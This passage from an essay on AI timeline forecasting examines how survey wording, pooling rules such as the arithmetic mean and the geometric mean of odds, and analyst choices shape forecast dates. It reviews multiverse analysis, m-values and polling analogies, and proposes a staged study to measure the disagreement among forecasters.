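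But even a small fraction of the effect would matter. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, a factor of 8. Both groups answered in the same format, so the format can't explain the gap between them unless it affected one group more, but it could have raised both figures. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

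### What the expert panel was asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. It surveyed them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The median forecast for AGI's arrival, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These are the years in which panelists expect more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists. Under the definition, AI must perform at least as well as a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, with the same limit of five times the cost of human labour.

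Assuming arrival before 2100 makes the estimated date earlier. The median answers were an 80% chance that the assumption holds and, if it does, a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one person had given these answers, their overall chance of arrival by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until around 2057. Reporting 2050 without stating the assumption therefore makes the estimate about seven years too early.

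The panel's dates may also have moved since the spring. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Mythos before the survey closed.

Asking what the panel will conclude lets the institute score the forecasts later without having to decide for itself whether AGI exists. But it makes the answers harder to interpret. The panel's first report, in 2025, mistakenly gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. Panelists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" from a list of three scenarios.

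titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had run together: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of panelists will pick it. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would pick "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress were rapid and a 20% chance if it weren't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

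0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

The same arithmetic works if 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case. The expected share is again 36%, although the person thinks the chance of rapid progress is only 23%. If every panelist had reasoned this way, an average answer of 23% would imply an average probability of rapid progress of only about 4%.

Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned this way. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. The institute maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the main findings, and titotal agrees that the rest of the report stands.

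Asking about the panel's future verdict is a defensible analyst choice, unlike the misdescription. titotal recommends keeping a question that can be scored and also asking directly how likely rapid progress is.

Better questions wouldn't remove the remaining disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

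total variation = uncertainty within each expert's forecast + disagreement between experts

Across all questions, about half of the variation came from differences between the experts' central estimates and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 7.8% of comparisons, not much more than the 5% expected by chance.

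### Combining the answers

Once the answers are in, someone has to choose a pooling rule, which turns many forecasts into one. Take 0.1% and 25%, the median risk estimates of the two sides at the start of the adversarial collaboration. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by two:

(0.1% + 25%) / 2 = 12.6%

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and then takes the square root of their product:

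√(1/999 × 1/3) = 0.0183, which as a probability is 0.0183 / 1.0183 = 1.8%

The two forecasts are the same, but one rule gives a risk seven times as high as the other.

The arithmetic mean makes sense for a reader who thinks one of the forecasters is right but has no idea which. That reader gives equal weight to 0.1% and 25%, which puts the overall risk at 12.6%. The arithmetic mean also limits how much an overconfident forecaster can skew the result. If the sceptic had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean of odds would have dropped to 0.18%.

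The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the arithmetic mean, which makes it the better rule if forecasters have good reasons for giving extreme probabilities, but the worse one if they are merely overconfident. Adamczewski compares the pair 1% and 10% with the pair 0.1% and 10%. The lower forecast is ten times lower in the second pair, yet the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

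Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that, when forecasters agree on the strength of new evidence, pooling before updating gives the same answer as pooling afterward. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. If both sides accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which multiplies everyone's odds by ten, it gives 59% when pooling comes first and 39% when updating comes first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change the weights, because the concerned forecaster had thought it more likely to appear. With that adjustment, both orders give 59%.

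The geometric mean of odds often can't be used directly because some respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, as many did in the 2023 survey. A single 0% makes the pooled odds zero, however many people disagree. An analyst can replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends on the cut-off. Raising the sceptic's 0.1% to 1% makes the pooled risk 5.5%, and raising it to 10% makes it 16%. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean of the survey's answers roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when answers outside cut-offs of about 10% and 90% were moved to the nearest cut-off.

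Averaging years instead of probabilities works even worse. Grace and colleagues recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. They avoided this problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski instead used the median of the curves and merged the two milestones, arguing that they are two wordings of one question.

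| Milestone and pooling rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's own calculations with the original method, so the date for occupations is 2110 rather than 2116. The average probability of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a large minority of respondents thought it might take many centuries. Averaging people's curves preserves both their uncertainty and their disagreement, while the median mostly leaves out the disagreement, so it looks more confident. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better rule, and chose it partly because taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same result.

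The type of curve made little difference. Adamczewski found that curves passing through every answer gave almost the same combined forecast as the original gamma curves, since most of the original fits were acceptable. Some were poor because gamma curves have two adjustable numbers and can't always pass through three answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

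Pooling rules matter less when forecasters broadly agree. Atkinson combined one forecasting group's AGI estimates using the geometric mean of odds and got results "pretty similar" to the group's own, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2043. The choice of rule matters most for estimates of catastrophic risk, which can differ by a factor of hundreds.

Readers then choose which result to quote. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two main dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations.

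## Whether multiverse analysis suits forecasting

A reader who sees a single date from a survey or model can't tell how far another reasonable choice would have moved it. Multiverse analysis, which Auspurg and Brüderl applied to the football data, shows this by reporting the result of every defensible combination of choices. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method for data already collected. Forecasting AI is a different kind of problem, which affects both how to run the method and how to interpret its results.

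### How the method works

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated the method on a psychology study of fertility and religious belief. The study had reported that single women in the fertile part of their menstrual cycle were less religious than other single women, and that the pattern was reversed among women in relationships.

They began by listing the decisions that turned the women's raw answers into a result. There were five, including which days count as fertile, who counts as single and whom to exclude. Then they listed the defensible options for each decision. They took many of these from the original researchers' other papers, which had defined the fertile days in four other ways. For the first group of participants, the options gave

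5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations

Sixty of these combinations were inconsistent, because they used a woman's reported cycle length at one step and a length calculated from her dates at another. Steegen and colleagues dropped them, ran the other 120 and showed the whole distribution of results. The published result was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result.

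In a second group, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. The results depended heavily on whether the analyst counted women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. A better-worded question would have removed that decision and left 70 combinations. Researchers can therefore use a multiverse analysis to find what they need to define or measure better.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes a similar method. It sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options that produced each one below it, to show which decisions go with high or low results. It includes only combinations of options that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't nearly duplicate one another. The paper's example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 combinations, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged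 from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 supported the claim with a significant result.

They also test the whole curve at once. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes to remove any real connection between names and deaths, rerun all 1,728 analyses, and repeat this many times. If the real curve looks like the shuffled ones, the data don't support the claim. This step has no obvious equivalent for a forecast date, because there is no hypothesis of "no effect" to simulate.

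The other steps carry over easily. A forecaster extrapolating time horizons could list the success rate used to measure today's horizon, the success rate required for the milestone, the years of data to use and the shape of the trend. A combination that measures today's horizon at 50% success and sets the target at 80% is incoherent, so the forecaster would drop it. Each remaining combination gives a date. Some researchers already use the method for projections. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) cites work on excess deaths, which analysts calculate by projecting how many people would otherwise have died. The projection depends on which earlier years they use.

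### Options that are not equivalent

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that analysts often include options that are clearly worse than others. Five decisions with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is better justified for every decision, only one combination is sound, and the other 31 can obscure its result.

They illustrate this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation directly increases depression by 0.20 on a standardised scale. They ran every combination of the predictors, sets of control variables and outlier rules they had listed, which gave 1,216 analyses. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, some of them in the wrong direction. Anyone who treated the median as a robust answer would wrongly conclude that inflammation has no effect.

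Much of the damage came from analyses that controlled for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect distorts the relationship between its causes. Del Giudice and Gangestad then removed the options they could show were worse. They also separated the analyses that controlled for fatigue from those that didn't, since a real researcher might not know which was right. This left two multiverses of six analyses each.

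Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions by what the analyst knows about the options. In some decisions the options are equivalent, so the choice is arbitrary. In others there is good reason to prefer one option. In the rest, the options may well give different answers, but nobody knows which is better. They recommend examining each option separately in this last case instead of pooling the results.

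Few of the decisions that matter most in AI forecasting are arbitrary. The choice between taking 80% of a speed-up directly or on a logarithmic scale is nearly arbitrary, since the two answers hardly differed. But the choice between exponential and superexponential growth reflects real uncertainty. One of them will describe the next few years better, and a date halfway between their forecasts may fit neither. Forecasts of different milestones answer different questions, so they also need separate multiverses.

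The drawback of this advice is that separate multiverses make more work for both authors and readers, as Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. They also expect uncertain decisions to be common in practice. Three milestones and two shapes of growth would already require six separate multiverses.

### The m-value

In July 2026, Miao and colleagues proposed a way to say how unusual one result is within a multiverse. A p-value takes the analysis as fixed and asks how often new data would give a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value takes the data as fixed and asks how often a different analysis would. For a reported result t₀,

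m(t₀) = 2 × the smaller of [share of analyses with a result ≤ t₀] and [share with a result ≥ t₀]

Every analysis in the set must pass a check for major errors. If researchers picked their analyses at random from this set, about 5% of reported results would have an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for human teams' estimates of how immigration affects support for the welfare state by comparing those estimates with their AI agents' analyses. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the typical 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of all human results, 40% of the statistically significant human results, and 16.7% of the agents' statistically significant results.

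Miao and colleagues attribute the excess to selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents' list of methods was incomplete. The calculation is at least cheap, since the agents' analyses cost about $100 in total.

An m-value also depends on how likely each analysis is to be chosen, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. The effect can be large, as the eight invented forecasts used earlier to explain variance shares show. They run from 15.2 to 60.5 months. If all eight are equally likely, the 60.5-month forecast has an m-value of 2 × 1/8, or 0.25, which is unremarkable. If only one analyst in ten would choose the 2,000-hour target behind it, its probability falls to 1 in 40 and its m-value to 0.05, even though the forecast and its justification haven't changed.

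A low m-value means that a forecast is unusual, not that it is wrong. Almost everyone underestimated AI progress in 2025, according to Todd's retrospective. An accurate forecast made at the start of that year would probably have had a low m-value.

### From many-analysts experiments to AI forecasts

In many-analysts experiments, competent teams reach different results from the same data. AI forecasters make at least as many decisions as those teams do, which is some reason to think that analyst choices cause much of the disagreement among AI forecasts. But the experiments differ from AI forecasting in several ways, some of which strengthen this inference and others weaken it.

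AI forecasters don't share a dataset. Staff at AI companies see results that outsiders don't, and people publish their forecasts months apart in a fast-moving field. Two forecasters could make all the same decisions and still give different dates. Some of the spread in AI forecasts therefore comes from differences in information, which the experiments removed by design.

Extrapolation, though, is a reason to expect forecasts to be more sensitive to analysts' choices than the experiments' estimates were. The football analysts estimated a relationship within the records they had, so the data limited how far a reasonable model could stray. A forecast covers years for which there are no data, so choices that hardly affect how well a model fits the past can have large effects on the forecast. Moss's exponential trend and simplest accelerating trend fitted the data about equally well but gave dates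 two and a half years apart.

The teams in the experiments also worked separately, at least at first, whereas AI forecasters read one another's work and reuse one another's parameters. Epoch AI, for example, took GATE's default training requirement from Cotra. This borrowing narrows the spread of estimates, but the organisers of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk recruited people because they disagreed, which widens it. It isn't clear which effect is larger in the published forecasts.

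Judgement is the hardest difference to deal with, because many AI forecasters adjust their model's output for reasons that no setting in the model represents. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A multiverse of model settings would miss this adjustment unless the analyst listed it as a separate decision.

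The experiments show that defensible choices alone can produce a wide spread of results, and there is good reason to expect the same in forecasting, but their percentages don't carry over. If two thirds of reanalyses fall outside a narrow band around a published effect, we can't infer from that what fraction of the gap between a 2027 forecast and a 2050 forecast comes from analyst choices.

Forecasts about well-defined events do have the advantage that they eventually turn out right or wrong, unlike estimates of the effect of skin tone on red cards. Election polls have the same advantage, and pollsters have run experiments much like the academic ones.

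### Two polls with many answers

Before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* gave four groups of analysts the raw data from a poll of 867 people in Florida. Gelman's *Trump +1 in Florida* lists their estimates and the newspaper's own. Hillary Clinton led by 4 points in one, by 3 in another and by 1 in two, while Gelman's group put Donald Trump ahead by 1. Gelman's group differed mainly because it adjusted for party registration. The sample contained more registered Democrats than the group expected among actual voters.

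Gelman considers the disagreement smaller than it looks. The standard deviation of the five leads is about 2 points, or about 1 point in either candidate's share of the vote. Sampling error for a lead in a poll of this size is roughly 3 points. The choice of analyst therefore mattered less than sampling error, whereas in the finance experiment it mattered more.

Trump won Florida by about 1 point, so the estimate furthest from the others was the most accurate. This may have been luck, since opinion could have moved after the poll, and one election isn't enough to rank the methods. But four of the five analyses had Clinton ahead, so going with the majority would have meant predicting the wrong winner.

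Political scientist Josh Clinton ran something closer to a multiverse analysis in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (2024). He took one national poll from October 2024 and weighted its 1,718 usable responses in different ways, each meant to make the sample resemble the electorate. The table shows some of the results.

| Weighting | Harris's lead over Trump (points) |
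|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Demographics of 2016 voters | 7.3 |
| Demographics of 2020 voters | 9.0 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, with 15% new voters | 6.7 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, with 5% new voters | 5.2 |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's figures for party support | 3.9 |
| 2020 demographics and Gallup's figures for party support | 0.9 |

Every row is defensible, and they differ by up to 8 points. The most important decision was whether to correct the balance between the parties, and whose figures to use. Switching from Pew's figures to Gallup's moved the lead by 3 points. Giving more weight to people who said they were likely to vote moved it by less than half a point. Pollsters couldn't know the right party balance until the election was over, much as forecasters can't yet observe the time horizon that corresponds to Automated Coder.

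Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points, so all these weightings were wrong in the same direction. Opinion may have shifted in the last three weeks. But Clinton had also pointed out that every weighting assumed people who answer polls hold the same views as similar people who don't. If that assumption is false, none of the listed weightings will fix the result.

Climate scientists divide the spread of their projections among natural variability, differences between climate models and differences between emissions scenarios. For global temperature, natural variability matters most over the next few years, and the emissions scenario matters most by the end of the century. The shares therefore depend on the time horizon, as they depended on the deadline in the invented AI example.

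AI forecasters could do as climate modellers do and separate uncertainty in their models from uncertainty about what people will decide. The AI Futures Project took a step in that direction when it agreed to forecast a world without deliberate slowdowns. But AI forecasters don't agree on the equations and have only a few years of data on time horizons, whereas climate modellers share well-tested physics and can check their models against more than a century of measurements.

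### A count of paths is not a probability

Agreement among most paths through a multiverse can be very weak evidence that their shared result is right, because the paths may not be equally plausible and many use the same data and assumptions. Readers still tend to conclude that the result is probably right, a mistake that Rohrer and colleagues discuss as the "illusion of probability".

An analyst can also change the share of forecasts that meet the deadline without learning anything new. Four of the eight invented forecasts (50%) fall within 30 months. Adding a target of 150 hours, close to the existing 167, makes it seven of twelve (58%). Adding a target of 1,800 hours instead, close to the existing 2,000, makes it five of twelve (42%). Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant options, but someone has to judge when two options are similar enough to be redundant.

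A more cautious reading treats every result from a justified path as possible, without assigning it a probability. The eight forecasts then give only a range of 15 to 60 months. This avoids the illusion, but a single extreme option can widen the range, and the range doesn't provide the odds a planner may need.

To get odds, the analyst has to give each model a weight. If wᵢ is the weight of model i,

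P(milestone by date t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + wₙPₙ(t)

The weights can start as judgements and then change according to how well each model predicts the data. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* describes similar work, including an approach that repeatedly discards models that fail predictive checks. For AI timelines, the data don't yet change the weights much. The AI Futures Project gave superexponential growth a weight of 45% in its first model. If the existing data were 1.2 times as probable under superexponential growth as under the alternative, an invented but realistic figure, Bayes' rule would raise that weight only to about 50%. The new weight would still mostly reflect the starting judgement, though readers could see that judgement and replace it.

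Weighting the models in a multiverse analysis can't make up for a model that nobody listed. Running thousands of settings of one simulation may seem thorough, yet every run could share a false assumption, as Clinton's weightings probably did. Most of the well-known timeline models make progress depend on effective compute, so a multiverse built from them would give no weight to the possibility that AI stalls for lack of an idea that more computation can't supply.

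Analysts can also choose options that widen or narrow the spread, as changing the target did in the invented example. Rohrer and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind, in which two groups ran specification curves on the same datasets about teenagers' use of digital technology. One group concluded that any association with well-being was small. The other disagreed with some of the first group's decisions, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

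Some partial remedies exist. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers to supply the options, so that no single author controls the list. Someone would also be more likely to mention a neglected type of model. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, uses AI agents to reproduce each paper's main estimate and then build alternatives. One agent fixes the list of alternatives before any agent estimates them, and no agent may read published criticism of the paper. Forecasters could also fix their lists in advance, but this would protect them less, because an experienced forecaster can guess what date a doubling time implies without running anything.

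Rohrer and colleagues, who include one of the method's inventors, think multiverse analysis works best as a tool for reflection and criticism. They are more doubtful about using it to persuade readers or to draw conclusions about the world. The same ranking makes sense for AI forecasts. A multiverse can show that a published date depends on one contestable assumption, which is useful even if the list of options is incomplete. But nobody has the nearly complete list or the good weights needed to conclude that AI will probably arrive by some year.

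### Scoring forecasts against events

Resolved forecasts could eventually supply better weights. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and want independent researchers to compare influential models' predictions with what happens. In one of the most detailed attempts so far, the forecasters graded their own work.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. To convert a pace into a new date, the group stretches the scenario's calendar:

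new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) / pace

The group puts the scenario's coding milestone at the start of 2027. A pace of 75% moves it to about August 2027. The range runs from 90%, which gives March, to 70%, which gives October.

This is a good score for a detailed scenario written sixteen months earlier, but the group says it depends on analysts' choices about which measures to include and how to combine them. The group dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computation, and left out one about a Chinese company's computation for lack of data. AI's contribution to the speed of research lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of that contribution at the scenario's starting point. The biggest miss was a prediction about public attention to AI, and the group wonders whether it chose a poor measure. The scenario's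 description of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, also seems to have been wrong.

Interim grades can also be reversed. The old model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown flaws in the model. In August he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he and his co-authors thought AI would probably match a company's best human researchers, not only its coders, during 2027.

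If the early part of a forecast proves accurate, that is also weak evidence about the rest, because rival models, such as exponential and superexponential trends, tend to give similar forecasts for the near future and different ones after that. Grading a single scenario can't show which of its assumptions were right, because two mistakes may have cancelled out.

Forecasters could learn more by scoring every forecast in a multiverse against later results. An analyst could take only the data available at the end of 2025, run every combination of trend shape, years of data and curve, and compare the predicted time horizons with those METR measured in 2026. The analyst would then give less weight to combinations that missed badly. One year of results wouldn't settle the shape of the trend, but repeating the exercise every year would gradually let analysts choose combinations by their track record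 instead of by judgement.

### Planning without agreement on a date

Governments can't wait for all these forecasts to resolve. Sarma and colleagues recommend using them to build scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely each one is. A multiverse suits this purpose well, since planners don't have to weight the paths if a policy works on all of them. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, tying worker support to observed effects on jobs, and safety measures to what AI systems can do, rather than tying either to a forecast date.

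They also recommend choosing triggers in advance. Under one trigger, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But Kwa's estimates of that share during 2026 range from 25 to 75%, depending partly on how one measures the speed-up from AI. Planners using those figures could reasonably disagree about whether AI had already passed the trigger, so they would have to choose the measure in advance as well as the threshold.

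Some decisions still require probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to divide it between measures that would help if AI transforms the economy within two years and measures that take a decade to take effect. The best division depends on how likely short and long timelines are, and a range of possible dates doesn't give those probabilities.

### A staged study of AI timelines

Researchers could measure how much analyst choices contribute to the disagreement by removing those choices one at a time, as the three-round economics experiment did. The general question might be when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company's technical staff. The same forecasters would answer it in four stages:

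| Stage | What the organisers fix | What forecasters still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the general question | Milestone, data, model form and numbers |
| 2 | The milestone | Data, model form and numbers |
| 3 | The milestone and the data | Model form and numbers |
| 4 | The milestone, the data and the model form | Numbers |

For stage 2, Automated Coder would be a reasonable milestone because several forecasters already use it. Most teams in the economics experiment misapplied their written definition, so as well as defining the milestone in writing, the organisers should describe ten or so imaginary AI systems, ask each forecaster which ones qualify, and resolve any differences before the forecasting starts. They should also state whether to assume a deliberate slowdown, and whether the date refers to a system's first use inside a company or its public release.

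In stage 3, everyone would receive the same data with the same cut-off date. The package could contain METR's time horizons, surveys of coding uplift, estimates of training compute and company revenue. Forecasters can't forget what else they know, but they can leave it out of the calculation and report whether it would have changed their answer.

Stage 4 needs two versions. A random half of the forecasters would use a model in which uplift grows exponentially, and the other half would use one in which growth accelerates. The difference between the groups' medians would measure the effect of this structural choice. The spread within each group would come from parameter choices and any remaining errors.

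At every stage, forecasters should give both the output of their calculation and their own overall belief, because a sceptic can work through an accelerating model without believing it. If the calculated dates converge while the beliefs stay far apart, the organisers have only stopped people from expressing their disagreement.

A comparison group would repeat the free forecast of stage 1 each time. Otherwise the organisers couldn't separate the effect of their restrictions from the effects of practice or of news during the study, which could easily be larger in this field. Independent reviewers should also check everyone's code, and the organisers should report the spread before and after corrections, so that errors don't count as analyst choices.

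Some forecasters will answer "never", so the main measure should be the probability of arrival by fixed dates, such as the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035. The interquartile range of the logarithm of the waiting time would be a useful second measure, as long as fewer than a quarter of the answers are "never". With 80 forecasters, that range would have a sampling error of about 13% if the answers roughly follow a bell curve, so the study could detect a halving of the spread but not a fall of a few per cent.

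The fixed order of the stages is a weakness, because the effect of supplying common data may depend on whether forecasters already share a milestone. The milestone, the data and the model form can each be free or fixed, which gives eight conditions. Testing all eight on people would take several hundred forecasters. Testing them on AI agents would be cheap and could show which restrictions interact, though the spread of the agents' forecasts would be a poor guide to the spread among human experts.

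The organisers should also ask at each stage for a forecast that resolves soon, such as the longest time horizon METR will have measured in six months and in a year. Scoring these forecasts would show whether the restrictions make forecasters more accurate or only bring them closer together.

If the spread is still wide at stage 4, the organisers can keep fixing one number at a time. Bertran and colleagues suggest using leftover disagreement among AI analysts in this way, to find which undocumented choices matter most. For coding uplift, today's value would be a good number to start with, since changing it from Kokotajlo's median to his rough lower bound shifts his date by about two years.
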